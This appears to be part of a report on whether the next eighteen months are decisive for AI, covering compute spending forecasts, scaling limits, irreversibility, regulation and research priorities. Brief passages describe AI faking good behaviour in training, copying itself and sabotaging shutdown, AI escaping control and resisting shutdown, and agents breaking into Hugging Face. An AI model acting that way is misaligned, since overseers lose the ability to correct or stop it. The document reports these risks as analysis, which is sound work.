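
Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $725 billion for 2026, which was 77% more than in 2025. Capital spending covers data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. If it kept growing by 77%, then *n* years after 2026 the four companies would spend

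$725 billion × 1.77^*n*.

If this growth continued, the four companies would spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $4.0 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. The United States produced roughly $30 trillion of goods and services in 2025. If that grows by 5% a year, including inflation, it will reach about $38 trillion in 2030. The four companies' spending would then equal nearly a fifth of it, compared with a little over 2% now. All private investment in the country, including houses and factories, is currently a similar share. By 2034 the four would be spending more than the whole economy produces. The comparison is rough because they also build abroad, but this growth clearly cannot last far into the 2030s.

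Financial analysts expect it to slow much sooner. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce, and The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* gives one by the bank UBS. ot.gr's *Moody's* (2026), a Greek report, gives forecasts by the credit rating agency Moody's and by JPMorgan. Nangle's *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (2026) cites S&P, another rating agency.

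| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Six American companies | $800 billion | over $1 trillion | |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | |
| UBS | AI spending by major technology companies | over $600 billion | over $1 trillion | Growth could peak in 2027 |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capital spending | just over half the 2027 figure | $1.4 trillion | Levels off in 2028 |
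| S&P | Six American companies | | | Over $7 trillion in total, 2026 to 2030 |

TrendForce's figures imply that spending growth falls from 106% in 2026 to about 60% in 2027. S&P expects six companies' total spending over five years to be about what four companies would spend in 2030 alone if the 77% trend continued. If spending starts at Moody's $800 billion, S&P's total implies growth of about 28% a year.

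JPMorgan's forecast matters most for the next eighteen months because it has spending growth ending in the middle of that period. Growth in computing power would then slow over several years rather than stop at once, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. Suppose annual spending was $0.2 trillion in 2024, $0.4 trillion in 2025 and $0.7 trillion in 2026, reaches $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then stays there. The total spent since the start of 2024 would roughly double during 2027, then grow by 52% in 2028 and 34% in 2029.

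### Memory, power and chips

Memory chips are already in short supply. In The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026), Sean Hwang of Moody's says that the two Korean manufacturers could not supply as much memory as the big American companies wanted in 2026, and that those companies would otherwise have invested more. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, an Italian account of Moody's research, reports that buyers have reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028. The shortage also raises prices. Meta gave higher component prices as a reason for increasing its 2026 budget, so some of the growth in spending comes from paying more for the same equipment.

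Electricity limits where and how quickly companies can build. Todd calculated that AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 at the sales levels of early 2025, and that another tenfold increase would raise that to 40%. Local connections become a problem long before the national supply runs out. Key4biz reports that a data centre can wait years for a grid connection in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, which is why several American projects plan to generate their own power. Most sites opening before June 2028 already have their power arranged, so this limit should matter more for the expansion planned for 2029 and 2030.

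Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI contrasts a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, planned to take two years, with Meta's Hyperion, a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts that needs four or five years and should open in late 2029 or 2030. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, so a manufacturer that decides in December 2026 to expand will add little capacity before the end of 2028.

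The leading AI companies can avoid a chip shortage for a time by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company whose share rose from 12% to 48% in three years would outgrow the world's supply by a factor of about 1.6 each year. It could not quadruple its share again, so within a few years its growth would depend on how many chips the world makes.

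Developers have also been increasing training compute by running the same chips for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, which explains about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If training compute is growing fourfold a year and runs stop getting longer, growth falls to about 2.9-fold a year unless companies use more chips to make up the difference.

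### Text and investors

Language models learn first from text that people have written, and the supply is finite. Longterm Wiki summarises Epoch AI's projection that developers will exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032. *Slowdown After 2028* combines this limit with slower growth in chips, and predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029. Repeating the last six years of scaling would then take 20 to 25 years, with no fresh text to train on.

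Running out of text is a less serious problem than it would have been in 2023, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. For example, a company can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. This produces almost unlimited data for problems whose answers a computer can check. It does much less to improve the open-ended judgement that METR and Epoch AI found lacking.

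The companies now depend far more on investors, who have not run out of patience. The six companies that Moody's follows generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, well short of the $800 billion they were spending. Hwang says their capital spending has exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time. According to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, Microsoft was the only one of the four largest spenders with cash left over after its investments, and it had trimmed its plans. AI shares fell sharply in November.

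A sudden stop in 2027 is nonetheless unlikely. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* counts more than $3 trillion in future commitments by five companies, including data-centre leases of up to 30 years. Moody's sees little risk of cuts in 2027 because the companies have already committed much of the money. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports that Moody's does expect growth to slow as investors pay more attention to returns. Nangle reports that none of the six largest spenders discloses its return on AI investment, so S&P has to assume that the spending will pay off. UBS says investors expect the companies to have spare cash again in 2028. If they don't, lenders are likely to demand higher interest or lend less, which would reduce spending in 2028 and 2029.

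Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reaches a more optimistic conclusion from similar evidence and argues that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It names a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown. Some of these have begun to appear, but so far they have only kept companies from spending even more.

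### Ord's forecast

Progress could also slow while the inputs keep growing, if each increase achieves less. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued that scaling gives poor returns, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error in predicting text takes a million times as much computing power. The error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of it. If compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. If spending stayed flat and chips improved by 35% a year, it would take 46 years. However, small reductions in this error have accompanied very large gains in ability.

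In February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Reinforcement learning had started from a small base, so companies could expand it cheaply. He thought they could increase it about tenfold before it used as much computing power as the initial training on text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Then further gains would cost far more. Scaling would still help, but maybe half as much as people had come to expect.

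Ord also expected progress to slow a bit in 2026, but this hasn't shown up in test scores. Epoch's index rose about as fast as before, and METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Ord had foreseen one reason METR's time horizons might keep rising. Companies can get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem, and this counts as progress on a test that ignores cost. His main prediction, for 2027 onwards, remains open, but a forecast based on diminishing returns alone would have been too pessimistic about 2026.

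### What could replace growth in spending

If spending on training stopped growing, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, down from twelvefold, because chips improve by 35% a year and algorithms by a factor of three. On the orders-of-magnitude scale that Aschenbrenner uses, progress would continue at a little over half its present speed, which would not feel much like a slog. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which would raise the speed to about 60% of the present rate.

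That calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without the extra computing power, which is doubtful because researchers need it for experiments. Todd points out that the number of researchers has also had to grow quickly to keep up the pace. If improvement in algorithms fell to 50% a year as well, effective compute would only double each year and progress would run at 28% of its present speed. The argument for "this decade or much later" is strong if algorithmic progress depends heavily on growth in computing, but otherwise fairly weak. AI that took over the research could get round the limit if the loop described in section 4 became strong enough.

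Cheaper computing could help in the same way, because a company with a fixed budget could buy more of it each year. Chip designers will probably keep improving their chips, but the memory shortage is currently pushing prices up, so this is an unusually bad time to count on cheaper computing to make up for smaller budgets.

A fall in investment could delay AI or end the present push, depending mainly on how long it lasted. Telecoms companies that failed after 2000 left behind fibre-optic cables that other firms used for decades, but AI chips become obsolete within several years. A five-year slump would leave them largely worthless, and many researchers would have found other work. After a slump of a year or two, companies would still have most of their chips and staff, as well as buildings with grid connections, which take longer to obtain than chips. A short slump would move the period of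 highest risk to around 2030, while a long one would spread the risk thinly over the following decades.

### Eighteen months or several years

A simple model shows how long the special period lasts. Suppose critical AI needs somewhere between today's effective compute and ten orders of magnitude more, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year until the slowdown, then doubles each year. The table gives the chance that critical AI arrives in each eighteen-month period if it has not arrived before.

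| Slowdown begins | To June 2028 | To December 2029 | To June 2031 | To December 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 16% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| December 2029 | 16% | 19% | 7% | 7% |
| June 2031 | 16% | 19% | 24% | 9% |

The percentages depend on the invented range of ten orders of magnitude. A range of twenty would roughly halve most of them but leave the pattern much the same. Risk rises while growth is fast, because each failure rules out the lower requirements and leaves fewer possibilities, then drops by more than half when growth slows. The next eighteen months are the most dangerous period only in the first row. In the other two, someone who gets through this period safely faces a higher risk in the eighteen months that follow.

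The first row holds only if growth in effective compute slows almost as soon as the window closes. Some evidence points to a slowdown in 2027 or 2028, including the nine-month limit on training runs and JPMorgan's forecast. But chips that companies buy in 2027 will be used to train models that appear in 2028 or 2029, after the data centres have opened and the training runs have finished. If spending levelled off in 2028, progress would therefore probably not slow noticeably until 2029 or later. The second row fits this timing better, and the third is close to Epoch AI's view. Both suggest a period of three to five years, and the essays that made the argument famous proposed nothing shorter. Aschenbrenner wrote of five to ten years from 2024, and Todd of a turning point between 2028 and 2032.

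The slowdown in the table is also sharper than a real one would be. If growth declined gradually from 2028 to 2032, no eighteen-month period would stand out much from those before and after it.

Spending plans should give some early evidence of which row is closest to the truth. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that Alphabet expected its capital spending to rise significantly in 2027. If in spring 2027 the large companies also expect significant increases for 2028, the first row will look much less likely, more than a year before the window closes.

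## Would what happens in so short a period be hard to undo?

Even if critical AI arrives before June 2028, the next eighteen months will settle little unless their effects last, though those effects needn't be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a stable worldwide dictatorship would destroy most of the future's expected value even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. It is more useful to ask how hard an event in 2027 would be to reverse in 2035, and whether those who wanted to reverse it would still have the power, than to ask whether its effects would last for ever.

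### A lead that nobody can close

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A small lead in AI might grow into one by compounding. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two economies on the same growth curve, one a little further along. Under ordinary exponential growth the leader stays ahead by a fixed proportion. If growth keeps speeding up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*^*n*) with *n* above 1, a leader with a head start of *c* is larger by a factor of

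e^((*t* + *c*)^*n* − *t*^*n*).

With *n* = 2 and a head start of *c* = 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. These ratios depend heavily on the head start. With *c* = 0.25, they are only 1.8 and 2.9, and the leader takes almost six times as long to become 20 times as large.

The model also leaves out copying by the follower, which happens quickly in AI. Chinese AI models were only three to six months behind American ones by the count in section 2. A temporary monopoly on a powerful technology doesn't guarantee lasting control of the world either. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not gain such control.

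A company might hold on to its lead by keeping its best model for its own research. In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard accused Anthropic of doing this and so widening a dangerous imbalance of power (quoted in Willison (2026)). METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up gives a rough idea of the effect. If Anthropic kept up 1.9 times its old pace for eighteen months while a rival six months behind stayed at the old pace, the gap would grow to about 22 months of progress at that old pace. Rivals are automating their research too, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

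The leader would then have to turn better software into power over other people. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents or shape regulation in its favour. Most of this would take years, and other countries would notice. A decisive advantage by June 2028 therefore looks unlikely unless the leader gains it by a much faster method, such as hacking.

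### Losing control of AI

Companies can usually withdraw a faulty model, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this could fail. A model with its own aims might behave well in training because doing so would let it gain power later. By the time anyone discovered this, it could have made many copies of itself and broken into the systems meant to shut it down. Some early experiments appear to show language models faking good behaviour to serve longer-term goals.

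Losing control of AI is the strongest case for lasting harm, because nobody could correct the mistake if the AI could outwit everyone who tried. Lesser losses of control are recoverable. The botnet that Amodei fears might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but engineers could clean or replace the infected machines. AI in 2028 will probably still depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so it would have to deceive, pay or threaten enough of them to keep itself running.

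### Power, values and rules

Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could do these jobs with total loyalty, and that a regime could keep replacing its AI workers with new copies of a model it trusted. They compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy them unchanged.

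Automating an army and a civil service would take much longer than eighteen months. But a group needs far less automation to seize a government than to hold it permanently. A group that took power in 2027 with the help of AI could spend the 2030s automating the jobs of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise have removed it.

Early choices can also last without anyone seizing power, because later choices build on them. Economists call this path dependence. The internet still runs on protocols from its early years, and American websites still rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects them from liability for most of what their users post. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that early rules for AI agents, such as who is liable for the harm they cause, could last in the same way. They also point to the last major agreement on outer space, which has barely changed in nearly 60 years. They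 expected governments to make new space agreements by around 2027.

Customers can become stuck too. A hospital that has trained its staff and arranged its records around one company's AI will find it expensive to switch. Narayanan and Akash Kapur wrote about this risk of "enterprise lock-in" in July 2026. Path dependence of this kind doesn't require a breakthrough, so it is the most likely way for the next eighteen months to have lasting effects, though it operates in any other eighteen-month period as well.

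### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who thinks people should work only on alignment now and leave everything else until later. The sceptic argues that if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can.

They accept this for some problems. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, searching for them by hand helps only in the years before that AI arrives. They also expect nanotechnology and methods for altering human preferences to come late, so they see limited value in preparing for them now, beyond having a few people develop expertise.

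The sceptic's argument fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. People might seize power using AI of intermediate ability, and they would then control the superintelligence that came later. Persuasive AI might also damage public debate before anyone had AI that could help govern its use.

It also fails when people can act only before superintelligence arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so earlier choices determine who is in charge at that point. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

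In MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting example, the United States and China agree that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will share with the other. Both could gain from this agreement while neither knows who will win. Suppose a government values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A 20% chance of controlling everything is then worth the same to it as a guaranteed 4%, so it should gladly accept a guaranteed 20%. But once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very challenging to make the loser believe the winner will keep its word.

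These arguments show that some things must happen before others, but not when. The researchers' bargaining power lasts until AI automates their work, whether that happens in 2028 or 2035, and the deal between rivals is available until one of them is clearly ahead. Concluding that either opportunity will end by June 2028 also requires a short timeline. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that waiting for certainty would mean waiting too long, and that much preparation takes little effort, like buying home insurance before there is any smoke. That is a good argument for preparation of this kind, but a weaker one for rules that would do a lot of harm if they turned out to be wrong.

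### The Collingridge dilemma

The dilemma Amodei mentioned in his June essay comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. By the time people know what harm a technology does, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol was a reversible mistake, but reversing it took decades and did nothing for the children it had already harmed. Oil companies began selling the fuel in the 1920s, and by the 1970s there was strong evidence that the lead was harming children. By then refineries and engines depended on it. The United States banned it for road vehicles only in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

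Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to revise. His advice applies to laws as well as machines, because an early law can entrench a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform society suddenly, warn of this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. If a law labels all AI used in insurance as high-risk, it treats software that rejects claims the same as software that only reads scanned forms. It may also make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for uses that the developer could not have foreseen.

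The dilemma is less severe if people learn about a technology faster than they come to depend on it. If AI spreads slowly, they may have time to see most of its harms while they can still change course.

### The case for slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the social process by which firms and people change how they work. A sudden improvement in methods doesn't remove the delays in the two later stages.

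Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from merely bringing in electric power. The large gains came after they had redesigned whole factories around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people, which took much trial and error.

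Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because they can't learn by crashing millions of times.

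Slow adoption also gives people time to correct mistakes. The self-driving company Cruise put cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. Losing its licence was a big part of why it fell behind, and its owner decided to close it. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators and customers can also penalise unsafe products in other uses of AI, provided somebody can trace the harm to the product.

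This view doesn't depend on AI progress being disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood that view. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again predicted that AI's effects would take decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalled a now-famous Silicon Valley figure telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers in a nearby field within eighteen months.

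In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they call the present a turbulent period and say institutions need serious reform, so they don't expect society to adapt without effort.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. One reason to expect faster adoption is that sufficiently capable AI could fit into a firm as a new remote employee does. It might also help to reorganise the office, which the electric motor couldn't do for the factory.

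### Adoption so far

The latest figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on the delay between use and results. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If adoption now follows the usual S-shaped curve, it will reach about a third of firms in another eighteen months and half in a little over three years.

Because most firms are small, the share of firms using AI probably understates the share of people whose employers use it. But it can also overstate how much AI is used, because a firm that uses AI for an occasional email counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

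Large companies are adopting AI faster, but with little reported benefit so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own reports, and adoption may take time to raise profits.

Software should be close to a best case for AI, but there too the gains shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently only one of the constraints on these developers, who still had to decide what to build, test it and find people who wanted it.

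Given these figures, a general economic upheaval before June 2028 is unlikely. Adoption need not take decades, though, since half of American firms could be using AI within four years. The figures are also for AI that needs a good deal of supervision, so they are a much weaker guide to how quickly firms would adopt AI that didn't.

### Commitments that changed

If early decisions about AI tend to last, the first rules and promises should be lasting already. Two prominent ones have not done well.

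The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. On 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply, an amending law postponed them to December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The amendment kept the Act's structure and added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

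Anthropic's promise changed more. Its scaling policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026, 29 months later, it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, so the promise doesn't cover a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

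These two cases and Section 230 suggest, but don't establish, that rules that suit the most powerful companies are more likely to survive than rules that restrain them. Section 230 has lasted for 30 years partly because the companies that grew rich under it defend it. Safety duties impose costs on firms that can lobby against them, and a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. This pattern should worry people who hope to make AI safe by winning promises before the window closes, and it also counts against the deal in which the winner of the race agrees to share. State AI laws such as California's are harder to abandon than company promises, but legislators can amend those too.

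### After a crisis

Opportunities to regulate can also return. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China has made lasting international rules for AI very unlikely in normal times. A crisis could change that by making inaction more damaging to politicians than cooperation. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, for example, governments agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked.

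Not every crisis leads to lasting international change. The financial crisis of 2008 led to stricter capital rules for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that still monitors the financial system. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber attacks, but little changed internationally. COVID-19 officially killed more than seven million people but produced almost no lasting international system for handling the next pandemic.

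Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the conditions in 2008. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers they needed. During the pandemic, governments disputed its origin and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. An AI disaster could resemble either crisis. A failure that halted payments in every large economy would meet most of the conditions for reform, whereas an attack that each government blamed on a rival would not.

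This makes it less likely that the next eighteen months are the last chance to regulate. But governments in a crisis mostly use the institutions and plans they already have, and they lose the opportunity to act once attention shifts. A testing institute or draft treaty from 2027 might therefore be most valuable in a crisis in 2031. Rules made in a hurry can also last, and countries with little say in the financial reforms after 2008 were still bound by the results. A chance to regulate after a crisis doesn't help if the crisis itself is irreversible.

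### Harms that slow adoption does not prevent

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that organisations' slow adoption of technology does not protect against deliberate attacks, because attackers don't have to go through the same process. They rely on better defences instead. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws faster than any human, yet defenders have gained more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they recommend stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on access to dangerous materials.

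Institutions also have to adopt those defences. Their slowness makes sudden job losses less likely, but the habits that keep a hospital from adopting AI quickly also keep it from repairing its software quickly, and attackers don't need a committee's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that the American government has so far done little to make society more resilient.

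AI developers are another exception because they use their own products first. Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research when only about a fifth of American firms used AI at all. A model can also do damage before it has any customers, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did while they were still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be taken out of service at once. The Hugging Face attack did come to light, as they would expect, but only after it had reached another company.

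| Harm | Does AI have to be in wide use first? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses across an occupation | Yes | Partly, over years |
| Dependence on one AI supplier | Yes | Yes, at a cost |
| Cyber attack on hospitals | No | Mostly, apart from any deaths |
| Theft or publication of a dangerous model | No | No, once others have copied it |
| Engineered pandemic | No | They could stop it but not restore the dead |
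| Seizure of a government with AI's help | No | Perhaps, until the new rulers automate the army |
| AI that escapes control and resists shutdown | No | Possibly not |

Some harms spread slowly and still become entrenched. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of social media, where regulators had years to deal with the algorithms that choose what people see. Researchers still disagree about how much harm those algorithms do, so the extra time helped little. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality, surveillance and concentrated power to matter more than sudden catastrophe. These harms build up over decades, so no single eighteen-month period is likely to be decisive.

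The sudden harms in the table could happen in the next eighteen months and be permanent, but they would be just as permanent in 2032. They make that period special only if the danger is greater now than it will be later. That might be true of pandemics if laboratories and governments are about to install much better screening, since an attacker in 2027 would face weaker defences than one in 2030. But if AI's abilities grow faster than the defences, the later attack would be more dangerous.

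## Does urgency distort research?

A belief that time is short can change what researchers work on well before anyone knows whether it is true. Critics say that it leads researchers to drop slow projects, skip long training and concentrate on today's models, and that talk of AGI displaces the field's other goals. Some of this would be sensible if AI were about to reach a critical level, because results that came too late would be of no use. Urgency distorts research only when it shifts effort more than the evidence about timelines justifies.

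### Projects that finish too late

Section 1's constant-hazard formula gives a rough idea of how far that is. If the median time to critical AI is *m* years, a project that takes *T* years has a chance of 2^(−*T*/*m*) of finishing before critical AI arrives. If its results are useless after that arrival, they need to be worth 2^(*T*/*m*) times as much as results available today. With a five-year median, a six-year project has a 44% chance of finishing in time, so its results need to be worth 2.3 times as much. With a twelve-year median, the factor for the same project is 1.4.

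Projects can easily differ in value by more than that, so a forecaster with a five-year median should still support some six-year projects. Someone who is 95% sure that critical AI will come first needs the results to be worth twenty times as much, and will drop nearly all six-year projects. People who favour short projects reply that long-term work may well arrive too late, and on the five-year median a six-year project has a 56% chance of doing so. That is a reason to start fewer such projects, but not to give them up entirely. Section 9 discusses Toby Ord's examples of work that takes many years.

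Google DeepMind has built a safety agenda around the possibility of short timelines. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company could put its safety measures in place quickly whenever it needed them. This favours measures that fit easily into how developers already build models.

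Developers first try to train a model to do what they intend. For example, two copies of a model can point out flaws in each other's answers, which helps a human judge penalise mistakes the judge would otherwise have missed. Developers also look for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those. In case training fails, they also limit what the model can access. A monitor that takes little compute to run checks the model's actions and passes suspicious ones to a more capable monitor. The monitors would be useful even if the research on training were still incomplete.

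The agenda assumes that AI's abilities won't jump far ahead without large increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort. If so, the company can test its methods on each new model, plan for the next few increases in scale, and leave the problems of much more powerful systems until later. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time once AI does research, but Shah and colleagues expect that AI would then do more of the safety work too.

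They leave out agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which include proving that a program meets its specification. Some safety approaches could give stronger guarantees than the ones they chose, but may not be ready in time. They also leave out "structural risks", which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems when no single one is at fault. They don't cover governance either, although they call it at least as important.

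Shah and colleagues leave slower bets out of DeepMind's agenda but write that they are worth investing in. They present the agenda as the main approach for a company at the frontier, which, unlike a university mathematics department, needs measures it can use on its next model. Urgency isn't their only reason for leaving things out. They set structural risks aside partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. The agenda would distort the field mainly if everybody else adopted it too.

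### Research on today's models

If AI reaches a critical level by 2028, one of a few companies will probably have built it, and a safety method that none of them uses will have little effect. That gives researchers a reason to study current models and to prefer methods that those companies are likely to adopt. It is hard to find out how many researchers do so.

Funders' priorities offer one clue. In a call for proposals on technical safety research, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas, starred its favourites and set a high bar for certain others. One starred area covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and unintentional misalignment in language models. But the call shows what the funder hoped to receive, which may differ from what it funds. A funder may also star an area because researchers can make progress on it, whatever the timeline.

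*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a survey of the field that organises about 800 links to recent work. One agenda it covers is "pragmatic interpretability". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and researchers who take the pragmatic approach use simple tools to look for specific dangers, such as hidden goals, instead of trying to work out the whole mechanism. Under evaluations, the review lists 34 papers on testing capabilities in general, 13 on autonomy, 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on measuring progress towards AGI. The reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of this and spent only about two hours on each entry.

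These lists show that many people study current models, but not that urgency is the reason. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would also run experiments on existing models. Nobody appears to have sorted safety research by how long it will take to become useful, or to have recorded which projects researchers dropped because of their timelines. Without such data, no one can say whether long-term work has declined, or how much urgency contributed to any decline.

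The number of theory papers could also grow while their share of safety research falls. By an automated count, safety papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. If theory had fallen from 20% of those papers to 10%, the number of theory papers would still have risen from about 20 to 37. Alarm about short timelines may bring people and money into the field that long-term research would never have attracted on its own.

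Defenders of near-term work also argue that it will still be useful if AGI arrives later, though how useful depends on the work. A particular test may be too easy for the models of 2028, but knowing how to build a good test stays useful for longer, and a system for monitoring agents could be useful for as long as companies run agents. The argument is fairly strong if AGI develops from today's language models, as DeepMind assumes in its agenda. If AGI comes in 2045 from a different kind of system, much of the present work on language models may be of little use, and work on general theory might have helped more.

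### Training and careers

The same calculation applies to someone deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate. With a median forecast of five years until critical AI, she has an even chance of finishing before it arrives. If she did nothing useful while studying, the doctorate would have to double the value of each later year of work to be worth the delay. With a twelve-year median, it would have to raise that value by only a third. Doctoral students usually publish research along the way, so the required increase is smaller still.

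Near-term work trains people too. A person who spends 2027 running experiments on language models will still know how to design an experiment in 2035. Such work is weaker training for subjects such as pure mathematics, where people often study for years before they can contribute. Entry-level jobs may also be getting scarcer at the companies where people would get this training. Junior specialists fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical staff, according to the Russian account of the company's internal study cited in section 4.

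No survey appears to count the people who have skipped a doctorate because of their AI timelines. Enrolment in safety training programmes wouldn't show how many have, because people join them for many reasons and some go on to a doctorate.

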